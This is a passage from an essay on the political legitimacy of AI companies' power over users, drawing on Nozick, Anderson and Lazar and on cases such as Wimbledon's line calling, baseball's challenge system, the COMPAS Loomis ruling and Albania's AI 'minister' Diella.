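Even if Chamberlain is entitled to every cent, that doesn't settle what else his success entitles him to. He may spend the money and decide whether to play next season. But the fans paid to watch him play basketball, not to let him rewrite its rules. Similarly, a company that sells a popular chatbot is entitled to its earnings and to run its product. It can set the price, choose the chatbot's tone of voice, and refuse to let it write obscene jokes. B4 is a claim to a further right, the right to set the terms on which people carry on an activity such as searching or learning.

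These rights are hard to separate when a product becomes the main way to do something. If Chamberlain bought every basketball court in the country and let nobody under six feet play, he could say he was only making rules for his own property. But Nozick thought property rights have limits. He held that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up through no fault of his. He thought, however, that a researcher who invents a drug may set his own terms for selling it, because this leaves others no worse off than if he had not invented it.

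An AI company can fairly compare itself to the researcher as long as people can still search, learn or apply for jobs in the old ways. If its product has driven out the old ways, the company is more like the owner of the last water hole. But Nozick's limit protects people only from being made worse off, and most users may well be better off than they were. The limit therefore restrains the company much less than Cohen would want, and it gives users no say in the rules.

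The philosopher Tamar Sharon makes a related distinction about Apple and Google's contact-tracing software. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, quotes her argument that the companies had a legitimate advantage in digital goods but converted it into advantages in health and politics. Sharon thinks legitimacy in health should come mainly from knowledge of epidemics, and in politics mainly from democratic accountability.

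### Private government

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most workers live under a government that is not a state. On her account, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. Such a government is private if those in charge treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. One of her examples is Apple, whose shop staff lost up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for managers to search their bags. People often reply that workers agreed to their jobs and can leave. Anderson compares this to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

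In the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that firms compete for workers partly by treating them well, and that this limits how badly an employer can behave. He adds that some rules that look oppressive protect other workers, as when a firm sacks someone whose racist posts upset her colleagues. Workers might also prefer higher pay to a greater say in how the firm is run.

Cowen's reply is persuasive when applied to a programmer with three job offers, but much less so when applied to someone who cleans chickens in a town with one factory. It also mostly concerns how well employers treat their workers. Anderson could accept that many treat them well and still object that workers have no standing to take part in decisions about their working lives.

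A chatbot company has less power over its users than an employer has over its staff, since it can't cut their wages and most of them can leave in minutes. Its power also works differently. Lazar notes that Anderson concentrates on orders backed by threats, whereas a chatbot mostly governs by making things impossible. But Anderson's main complaint applies even without threats. If a company treats its rules as none of its users' business, those users are under a private government too, though usually a much milder one than an employer's.

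AI strengthens private government more obviously when employers use it on their staff. A program that times every task lets a manager enforce rules that she could not have enforced by walking round the building. Such programs could also weaken Cowen's argument from competition. If rival warehouses all buy the same one, a worker who resigns because of it will have to work under it again in his next job.

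### People who never signed up

Anderson's workers at least have a contract with the firm that governs them. Many people affected by AI systems have no dealings with the companies behind those systems, so user counts leave them out.

Taylor gives an example from South Africa, where the government hired Cash Paymaster Services, a company owned by the technology firm Net1, to distribute welfare payments electronically. The company used the data it gathered to let other parts of Net1 sell products to welfare recipients and take payment directly from their welfare accounts. A court case exposed corrupt practices, but the company kept its contract because the country could not do without it. Recipients could hardly refuse the services of the firm that paid them, and the company counted them as users even though the government had chosen the firm for them.

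Pupils are often in a similar position. A school district buys a tutoring program, and the children have to use it. Locke held that a father cannot bind his son to an agreement once the son is grown, but he accepted that parents have authority over young children. Parents might therefore consent to the tutor on a child's behalf, and perhaps they have done so indirectly by electing the school board. If so, any right to choose the tutor belongs to the board. The company's contract to supply the tutor does not give it a right to decide what the children should learn.

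When a hospital buys a program that decides whose scan a doctor reads first, the user is the doctor, not the patient. The patient has probably consented to treatment, and he may trust the hospital to arrange its queues sensibly. But he knows nothing about the program, so it would be hard to say that he has agreed to its order of priority. Migrants are even further from giving consent. Taylor describes how the EU invited companies to produce migration statistics from large collections of data, and how some of them set out to track and predict migrants' movements for border authorities. In 2019, when someone asked Frontex, the EU's border agency, for its documents on these projects, it found 28 and withheld 27, citing commercial interests. Migrants could not have given informed consent to methods that companies and governments kept secret.

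A company that controls how customers find other businesses can impose rules on those businesses. A family hotel may never have used a chatbot, but if travellers ask one where to stay and it names only hotels that supply their prices in a certain format, the family will have to adopt that format. The travellers chose the chatbot freely and may like it, but they cannot consent to the company's rules on the hotel's behalf.

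Voters are the largest group of all. Taylor cites research showing that younger American adults get political news mainly from social media, so its algorithms greatly influence which topics they hear about. Someone who has never had a social media account still lives under the government these younger adults help elect.

A company could not solve this problem by asking every voter to sign an agreement. Some would refuse, and voters could not each have the public debate they wanted, because they share one set of elections and their choices about the news affect each other. Individual consent is enough for using a chatbot to write a wedding speech, because one person can refuse without deciding for anyone else. When people must live under the same rules but disagree about them, they need a way to decide together, and the usual proposal is some form of democratic authorisation.

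## Cases in which machines were given a power to decide

Two tennis players who disagree about whether a ball was out need someone to decide for both of them, and at many professional tournaments a machine now does it. Baseball, the American courts and the Albanian government have also given machines a part in decisions that only people used to make. In each case some person or body gave the machine its role. Good performance was sometimes a reason for doing so, but it was never enough by itself, as chess shows most simply.

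### Chess engines

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Chess programs, known as engines, have improved so much since then that one running on a phone can beat any human player. Professionals train with them, commentators use them to see who is winning, and amateurs review their games with them. If performance or popularity gave an AI system the right to decide, engines would have a better claim to run chess than almost any AI system has to run anything else.

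Chess engines have no authority over the game, however well they play. At tournaments under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a human arbiter settles disputes, and a player who consults an engine during a game is cheating. If two players agree to a draw in a position that an engine would win easily, the draw stands.

FIDE has sometimes changed the rules of chess in response to computer analysis. A player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the 1980s computer analysis showed that some endings take more than fifty moves to win, and FIDE raised the limit for several of them. In 1992 it went back to fifty moves for every ending. The analysis was still sound, but it couldn't show how long a player should have to defend a lost position.

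One could object that chess engines are good at playing chess, whereas an arbiter has to judge things like whether a player touched a piece or whispered to a friend. In tennis, however, the machine is good at exactly what the officials used to do.

### Line calling in tennis

Electronic line calling uses cameras to track the ball and calculate where it landed. The makers of Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, have long quoted an average error of a few millimetres, which is probably better than a line judge can manage when the ball is moving fast. But if a ball lands one millimetre out, a system with an error of three millimetres may still call it in, and nobody on court has a better instrument to check the call.

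Wimbledon first used automated line calling only for appeals. From 2007 to 2024, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), line judges made the calls and players could challenge them. In 2025 the All England Club, which runs the tournament, replaced the line judges with a system that RNZ (2025) describes as having more than 450 cameras across 18 courts. By then, eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025) reports, every event on the men's ATP Tour and many women's tournaments were using automated calls. Accuracy presumably mattered a great deal to the club, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the club had already trusted the cameras to overrule its line judges for most of two decades.

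The French Open was by then the only one of the four Grand Slam tournaments that still used line judges. The ball leaves a mark on its clay courts that the umpire can inspect, so the tournament may have less to gain from cameras. But the men's tour uses automated calls at its clay tournaments too, so the surface didn't force the organisers to keep line judges. Much the same equipment as Wimbledon's was available to them, but its popularity elsewhere didn't oblige them to adopt it. A follower of Raz could say that the cameras lack authority in Paris because nobody there obeys them, but players would start to obey them only if the organisers told them to.

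The Wimbledon system failed on 6 July 2025, in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. At four games all in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long, and the system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. AP reported that he ordered the point replayed because Wimbledon had also scrapped its old replay review. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game, and told him, "You took the game away from me." She went on to win the match.

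The club's investigation found that staff had switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game, during which the system missed three calls. According to GB News' *Wimbledon issue apology after astonishing electronic fault*, nobody had told Helwerth that it was off, and he had made two of the three calls himself. The club apologised to both players and, as Sky Sports reported, made changes to the system. The club blamed human error and said it still had full confidence in the accuracy of the ball tracking.

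That defence is partly fair, because the tracking hadn't misplaced the ball. But players are subject to the whole arrangement, including the person operating it, and an accuracy figure for when the cameras are running leaves out the chance that they aren't. The club had also removed the players' right to challenge a call when it gave the machine more to do. When the machine failed, an umpire who could see that something had gone wrong could only have the point replayed.

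According to RNZ, the Russian player Karen Khachanov said that without line judges the courts seemed too big and players felt lonely, a problem that better cameras wouldn't fix.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball (MLB) also uses Hawk-Eye cameras, but gives them much less power. A pitch the batter doesn't swing at counts as a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and as a ball if it misses. The umpire behind the plate has always made this call, and players have always argued about it. CBS News' *MLB approves robot umpires as part of challenge system next season* (2025) cites MLB's figure that 61.5% of the previous year's ejections of players, managers and coaches involved such arguments.

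Umpires in Major League Baseball still call every pitch, but since the start of the 2026 season the pitcher, catcher or batter has been able to challenge a call by tapping his cap or helmet. He must do so immediately and without help. The cameras' measurement then decides the call, and the scoreboard shows the result. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. In extra innings, a team with none left gets another.

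MLB tested the automated ball-strike challenge system in major league spring training in 2025. Teams made just over four challenges a game, and about half succeeded. Catchers had the highest success rate, at 56%, and pitchers the lowest, at 41% (MLB, 2025). Each challenge took around 14 seconds (Michigan Public, 2025), so the system corrected about two calls a game and added roughly a minute of playing time.

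Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so these figures don't mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. The figures don't measure the cameras' accuracy either, because a challenge counts as successful when the cameras disagree with the umpire. Testing the cameras would require measuring the pitches in another way.

MLB also had to define the strike zone that the cameras would measure against. Baseball's rule book had traditionally described the zone by parts of the batter's body, from just below the knees to halfway between the shoulders and the belt. For the challenge system, MLB defined it as a flat rectangle as wide as the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a man six feet tall, that is from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground. Somebody had to choose these percentages, because camera measurements couldn't show which ones were right, and a small change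 would have helped either batters or pitchers.

MLB's Joint Competition Committee, which consists of six team owners, four active players and one umpire, had the power to adopt the system. The league and the players' union created the committee through a collective agreement. The owners have a majority on it, so the players couldn't have blocked the change by themselves. Still, unlike players at Wimbledon, they had helped create the body that made the decision and had votes on it.

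The committee could have let the machine call every pitch. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said that the players' strong preference for challenges was a key factor in deciding against this, and that the challenge format preserves the umpire's role. AP's *MLB will use robot umpires in 2026* mentions the survival of pitch framing as another advantage. Framing is the catcher's skill of receiving a pitch outside the strike zone so smoothly that the umpire calls it a strike. Many people in baseball consider it part of the game, though anyone who cared only about correct calls would see it as a trick played on the umpire and be glad to get rid of it.

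The cameras track every pitch, including those that nobody challenges. If a team has no challenges left and the umpire makes a bad call, the call stands, even though the correct answer is available in seconds. This is a clear case of people accepting that a machine has better judgement and still limiting its right to decide. The players preferred this limit, even though they are the people most affected by the mistakes it leaves uncorrected. A critic might still call it irrational, since it lets known mistakes decide some games.

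### Risk scores in Wisconsin

COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, came into sentencing more gradually. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for its officers across the state, and the scores then began to appear in the reports judges read before sentencing. Some other states were more deliberate. A Kentucky statute, for example, requires sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment.

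The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed this practice in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

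Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the COMPAS score was based on the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account.

The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Researchers often measure the accuracy of such tools as the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A guide for courts reported that earlier studies of COMPAS had found values between 0.50 and 0.73. In California, a 2007 review found little evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but its violence scale did not. Another study found that four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier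 arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. The news organisation ProPublica had recently reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones, which Northpointe disputed. Four years after choosing COMPAS, Wisconsin had not finished a study of how well it worked on the state's own population.

No justice dissented from letting judges use the scores, but the court set conditions. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a score must warn the judge about the trade secrecy, the reliance on group data, the concerns about race, the lack of a Wisconsin study and the fact that Northpointe didn't develop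 COMPAS for sentencing. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

Letting a score count towards a sentence but never decide it is a sensible distinction, but hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can say the same, and even an honest one may not know whether it's true. And if everything else in a case is evenly balanced, a score that carries any weight will decide it.

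A wrong score may not be as obvious as the error at Wimbledon, where everyone could see that the ball was out. If a judge keeps a man in prison partly because his score was mistakenly high, the man has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

The case also shows how a private firm can gain influence over who is locked up without anyone deciding that it should. Stone and Mittelstadt's point about pre-trial detention applies to sentencing too. The department chose a tool for its officers, and judges had long had the right to consider whatever helped them. Northpointe decided how much each fact about a person should count. According to the department's own guidance, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. Legislators could have debated how far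 youth and unemployment should count against someone. Loomis could check his answers to the 21 questions on the form, but he couldn't see or dispute the weights.

The judges couldn't see the weights either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it, which she thought was a mistake. After the ruling, equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, published *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, which said the court had affirmed the tool's use in sentencing. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's warnings. Both were accurate, but a customer who read only equivant's account might think the court had endorsed COMPAS, when it had only permitted its use under certain conditions.

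### An AI minister in Albania

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. It is still unclear how much power came with the title. According to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), Rama assigned it to handle public procurement, where corruption is a serious problem, and argued that giving officials less discretion over contracts would reduce bribery and favouritism.

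Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figures that by September Diella had handled 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bore its digital seal. These figures suggest that the assistant was popular, or at least that people who needed documents ended up using it, but they aren't evidence that it could tell an honest bid from a corrupt one.

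The legal act was more modest than the publicity. Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama as prime minister and the other appointing his cabinet, made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Parliament then approved the new government with 82 votes out of 140 seats, Dnews' *Αλβανία* reports. Opposition politicians objected that Diella was neither human nor an Albanian citizen, and that it could lead to new forms of corruption. After the vote, the leader of the Democratic Party's parliamentary group threw a copy of the constitution towards Rama.

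Thirty-nine of the party's members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court did not rule on the merits, because the decrees were addressed to one person and laid down no general rules, and because the members had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers.

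The court nevertheless described Diella as an AI platform that helps to process data on public contracts and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. Nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the wider principles that using a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible for whatever the system does. The court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

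Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister has to be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised and was not just a question of image.

The majority's principles are sound, but they concern who formally holds a power. If officials came to sign whatever contract Diella recommended, they would still hold the power in law, but the people who built and ran the system would in practice choose the winners. The court requires human oversight to prevent this, though Loomis's case suggests that it is hard to tell whether an official has made up his own mind. Rama once said of Diella, half joking, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father," which might worry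 a company bidding against one of his friends.

The decrees remain in force, but Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has also challenged it. In February 2026 she sued the government and asked the court to suspend the "minister". She says that her contract covered only the assistant on the services portal and that nobody asked her about any other use. The government called the suit meaningless.

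### The cases compared

In these cases, how much power a machine had did not depend on its performance or popularity. Game-playing engines outplay every human but have no power to decide anything, while COMPAS was used in sentencing before Wisconsin knew how well it worked there. Nearly all of men's professional tennis had adopted automated calls, but this did not bind the French Open. Diella's user interactions came from a different role from the one in which it was given power. Each machine's role depended on what the body in control of the activity chose to allow, except that several bodies allowed the use of COMPAS without any of them deciding on its role as a whole.

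| Case | Measured performance | User base | Who conferred the power | Scope | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Beat every human player | Professionals and a great many amateurs | Nobody | None; players may not consult them during tournament games | None needed |
| Line calling at Wimbledon | Average error of a few millimetres, according to Hawk-Eye's makers | All men's ATP Tour events and many women's tournaments use such systems | The All England Club | Every in-or-out call | Players lost the right to challenge in 2025; the umpire can order a replay if the system fails |
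| Baseball's challenge system | Overturned about half of the calls that players challenged in 2025 tests | Every major league team | A committee of six owners, four players and an umpire | Only the pitches that players challenge | The system is itself an appeal from the umpire |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | 0.50 to 0.73 in earlier studies, where 0.5 is chance; no completed Wisconsin study by 2016 | Corrections staff across the state | The Department of Corrections chose it; the state Supreme Court let judges consider it | One factor in sentencing, which may not be decisive | Defendants can correct their answers and dispute the score, but cannot see the weights |
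| Diella | No figure for judging bids; the government cites only use | 972,000 interactions as an online assistant | Nobody gave it a public power; decrees made the prime minister responsible for it | Processing data on public contracts, according to the Constitutional Court | Responsibility stays with the official who holds the legal power |

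## What further justification would be needed

The All England Club could use cameras to make line calls because it already had the right to run Wimbledon. Nobody has a comparable right to decide how everyone searches, writes or learns, so an AI company that sets the terms of those activities must get its authority from somewhere else. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several sources, but most of their proposals answer only one or two of Lazar's questions about who may hold power, how they must use it and what they may use it for.

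### Authorisation by the people governed

Lazar thinks governing power should be held by whoever the governed have authorised through democratic procedures. If a party holds power only because the governed gave it and can take it back, the governed also have power over that party, which restores their equality and their control over their common life. Lazar also thinks living under democratic institutions is part of being equal and self-governing, not just a means to it.

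Authorisation also affects how strong a complaint people have about mistakes, which anyone who rules on disputes will sometimes make. Suppose a moderation system wrongly removes a shopkeeper's advertisement. On Lazar's view, her complaint is weaker if the people running the system took proper care and were democratically authorised. She had a chance to take part in authorising them, even if she didn't vote, and they were doing a job the community needs done. A company that appointed itself can't give her either reason.

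Majorities can authorise terrible things, however. If voters decided that AI tutors must teach children to distrust a religious minority, the vote might settle who decides about tutors, but the rule would still fail the "what" question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) defines democratic decisions by a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage, and adds that the idea of democracy often includes human rights, the rule of law and checks on institutions. On that understanding, a court that struck down the rule would be upholding democracy. A developer would also be right to refuse to build the tutor, as a teacher would be right to refuse to give the lesson, but refusing would not give either of them a right to write the curriculum.

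### Delegation

Voters and their representatives can't decide everything, so legislatures delegate. In 1998 the British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The Treasury sets an inflation target, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write to the chancellor to explain why. The Treasury can take over temporarily in an extreme emergency. Voters don't elect the Bank's officials, but they do elect the politicians who gave the Bank this task and can take it away by repealing the law.

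A legislature could delegate a task on similar terms to a public agency that uses an AI system, or to the company that runs one. This would answer the "who" question indirectly, and much of the "how" question. Test scores would then be a sensible reason for choosing one system over another.

The delegate has to keep to the task, though. Lazar says that an explanation of any decision should include an audit trail, which shows who made it, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the people. He thinks the trail breaks in online copyright. Governments leave much of the enforcement to digital platforms, which are usually protected from lawsuits over pirated material if they take it down promptly. Platforms remove too much because leaving up a pirated film risks an expensive lawsuit, while removing a lawful parody risks little more than an angry user. Legislatures asked them to enforce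 copyright law, but Lazar argues that in practice they are rewriting it, which nobody authorised them to do.

Delegation also depends on whether the legislature can tell how well the delegate is doing. If Rost is right that people couldn't judge the performance of a vastly more capable system, they couldn't safely delegate to it either, because they wouldn't know when to take the power back.

### Public reason and publicity

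Public reason is the idea, most associated with Rawls, that people who hold political power should justify it with reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies can reasonably accept. It resembles Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Suppose a benefits agency investigates regular churchgoers less because its program has found that they are less likely to make false claims. Even if the correlation is real, an atheist could reasonably reject churchgoing as a reason for the state to trust her neighbour more than her.

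This test mainly answers the "what" question. It rules out some reasons but doesn't determine who may choose among the rest, and a company could meet it without consulting anybody. Lazar thinks the values built into systems that act in the public's name should perhaps pass this test, but that it probably matters more that the values are on the public record, so that people can object to them.

His publicity requirement makes that demand more general. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them have the right to govern and are doing so properly. Lazar imagines a state that pursues good ends but whose citizens cannot find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any authority. He thinks such a state could neither follow proper procedures nor have authority.

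In one of his arguments, he compares authorisation with consent. Authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is. Other people need to know about the agreement too. If you see a man driving off in your neighbour's car while she is abroad, you have reason to stop him unless he can show that she lent it to him. People also can't effectively withdraw their authorisation if they can't tell whether it is still in force.

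To show what an explanation can reveal, Lazar uses the example of Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. The system applied an income-averaging rule that it had no right to apply. Suppose a man earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging his 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so he appears to have been earning while he claimed. People can see this error without understanding machine learning, but only if they know the rule.

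Under Lazar's publicity requirement, people need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, who made the main choices, and whether a trivial change in someone's details would have reversed the result. They don't need a technical account of every calculation inside the model. An explanation of the system as a whole is often enough, provided that someone can explain a particular decision when asked.

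Companies reply that some systems work only if their details stay secret. If a search engine published its ranking method, spammers would exploit it. Lazar accepts this, but says the company can explain the method in private to the public's elected representatives, as armed forces do with military secrets. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the representatives have their own experts, since otherwise they could not check the company's explanation.

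Procedures must provide more than openness. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online society whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its rulers never have to threaten or punish anyone, and its residents never have to decide whether to obey. We can still ask what gave the rulers the right to choose what is possible, and residents can resist only in ways the rulers allow. Lazar concludes that people need some room to resist when the official ways of restraining their rulers fail. A company that makes all disobedience impossible removes this protection, even if it publishes every rule.

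### Integration, familiarity and contestation

Abiri is concerned with descriptive legitimacy, and he proposes three principles that regulators could follow to make it more likely.

Abiri uses "integration" to mean making the rules in institutions that people already expect to make binding rules, such as legislatures, public agencies, city governments and professional bodies with public duties. The public should be able to see who wrote the rules and petition for changes. "Familiarity" means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use. He suggests a plain-language rulebook, always kept in the same place, with a log of changes and a short explanation whenever an important trade-off changes. "Contestation" means a credible second look at a decision, with published deadlines, an impartial reviewer who can see the records, and remedies that correct the result and, if the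 rule was at fault, the rule too.

Suppose an online marketplace closes a woman's shop because its software flags her goods as counterfeit. Under Abiri's principles, she could find out which public body approved the rules, read the rule she is accused of breaking, and take her case to someone the marketplace doesn't control. Integration concerns who has the power, while familiarity and contestation concern how they use it. None of the three determines whether the rule about counterfeits is good.

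An institution can also win recognition without deserving it. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people in China more likely to see a policy as legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. He warns that AI companies could do something similar by setting up review boards and consultations that change very little. His conditions guard against this, since he wants reviewers from whom the company can't withhold information and appeals that people sometimes win. But a survey showing that the public accepted the arrangement wouldn't establish whether it met those conditions.

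### Scaling the demand to the stakes

Lazar, Abiri, and Stone and Mittelstadt all ask for more justification as a system's effects become more serious, and nobody proposes all of these requirements for a spelling checker. This makes sense because greater power gives rise to greater complaints, while consultations, appeals and audits take money and time even when little depends on them.

One of Himmelreich's objections to democratising AI is that broad participation uses a lot of resources, which he argues leads to injustices. For example, if a council decides everything at evening meetings, people who work nights or look after small children will have less say than people with time to spare. Requiring less participation when less is at stake meets much of this objection, as two examples show.

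In the first, a public library uses a program to recommend novels. A bad suggestion gives a reader a dull evening, and she can ignore the program or ask a librarian. The librarians' existing right to run the library answers the "who" question. For the "how" question, it is probably enough to post a notice that a computer makes the suggestions and to provide an address for complaints. The "what" question needs slightly more thought, because readers could fairly complain if publishers were secretly paying for recommendations.

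In the second case, a government wants a program to decide claims for disability benefit. A refusal may leave someone unable to pay her rent, and she can't apply anywhere else because the same program decides every claim in the country. The legislature should have to pass a law that permits the program, makes a minister answerable for it and limits what it may do. The law could, for instance, let the program decide new claims but not stop payments that people already depend on, and make the permission lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it.

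The agency would have to publish the rules in advance, give reasons for each refusal and let claimants appeal to a human tribunal with access to the system's records. Auditors would report how often the tribunal overturned its decisions for each type of disability, since a good average can hide bad results for people with rare conditions. Elected representatives would also have to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal.

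The benefits program needs a lot of democratic control but no new democratic institutions, which supports another of Himmelreich's objections, that broader participation would duplicate existing governance structures. He is right where a legislature, a ministry and a tribunal already oversee an activity. His objection is weaker where no public body has made rules, as when a company decides how its chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people's questions about politics.

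Stakes can also be high when no single decision matters much. If one company supplied the recommendation program to every library in the country, each suggestion would still be trivial, but the company would have a large influence on which authors found readers, and the head librarian of one town couldn't authorise that kind of power. Lazar says that in cases like this, explaining the system's overall effects is more urgent than explaining its individual decisions.

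### What companies have set up

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, is the best-known attempt by a technology company to limit its own power. Lazar thinks the Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he concludes that it "lacks authority to govern" because its position comes from a decision the company made on its own.

The Oversight Board differs from a court, although both owe their existence to somebody else's decision. Voters choose the legislature that sets up a court and can replace it, and the court applies laws that the legislature or its predecessors made. The Board applies rules that Meta wrote, and it relies on Meta to provide information and carry out its recommendations. It regulates how Meta uses its power but doesn't authorise Meta to have it.

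AI companies' published rules for their models have the same limitation. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model specification set out how each company wants its models to behave, which helps users and critics tell a deliberate policy from a fault. Anthropic's latest constitution, published in 2026, also ranks its main priorities, which the first one didn't. But the companies still write these rules themselves, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that the companies' choices about what to include are often opaque and lack sufficient public input.

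Kolt and colleagues suggest relying more on rules that democratic institutions have already made. They propose designing AI systems to comply with the law as if they were people, so that a system marketing a product wouldn't make fraudulent claims even if the law on fraud didn't apply to it. The content of such rules has a democratic origin, unlike that of most company policies. But they present legal compliance as a minimum, since the law leaves a great deal open. A chatbot that obeys every law still needs some approach to discussing abortion, and its developer will usually have chosen that approach.

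Several companies have asked the public for help with such choices. Anthropic invited a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and assess one another's proposals. It removed duplicates, made slight changes and used the resulting principles to train a research model. Anthropic later used one of the group's principles in training a model that it released. OpenAI has funded experiments with public input, Meta has held "community forums", and Google DeepMind has run its own project.

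Ovadya and colleagues provide a scale for judging how much power such exercises hand over. They took the idea from the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars, which range from full control by the driver to full control by the car. One of their examples is deciding how far an AI system may go to persuade people.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
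| 1 | The company, after hearing the public's recommendations |
| 2 | A democratic process writes the rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them on grounds or by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | A democratic process writes the rules and the company can't veto them, though an agreed procedure may find them unworkable |
| 4 | As at level 3, but a new process also starts automatically in set circumstances, such as the release of a new model |
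| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes take place |

Anthropic's exercise belongs at level 1, because the company chose the question, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with them. It is evidence of what some Americans wanted from a chatbot, but the participants had no power to authorise anything.

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend that companies go straight to level 5. Their levels measure how much power a company has given up. A badly informed or unrepresentative panel might make a worse decision than the company would, and that decision could then be hard to undo. A company can also use different levels for different decisions, or bind itself for only two years.

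A company that let a panel of citizens overrule it would certainly have less power, but it is less clear that it would also have authority. If the company chose the panel's subject and could refuse to hold another one, the panel would meet only when it suited the company. The higher levels improve on this by taking those choices away from the company. But people outside the panel might still object that they never agreed to let its members decide for them, so it would help if a legislature had set up the process.

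### Laws and promises

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that each country write its own constitution for AI and require the developers of powerful models to train them on it. Abiri recommends an hourglass-shaped process in which the public takes part at the beginning and the end. The government would first teach people about the subject and collect their proposals. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then write the text, largely in private so that they could bargain freely. Finally, the public would debate the draft and approve it, perhaps in a referendum.

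A special court would hear complaints that AI systems had violated the constitution. If it found, for instance, that a lending program had turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, its ruling would join a public collection of precedents used to train later models. Independent auditors would check whether companies had complied, and the state could fine violators or protect compliant companies from some lawsuits.

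Of the arrangements considered here, this one comes closest to authorising the power itself. Companies would still build the models, but they would apply rules the public had made, much as the Bank of England pursues a target it didn't choose. But the authorisation would cover only what the constitution covered. A company that used its model to take over a country's schools couldn't defend itself by saying that the model's answers followed the public's principles.

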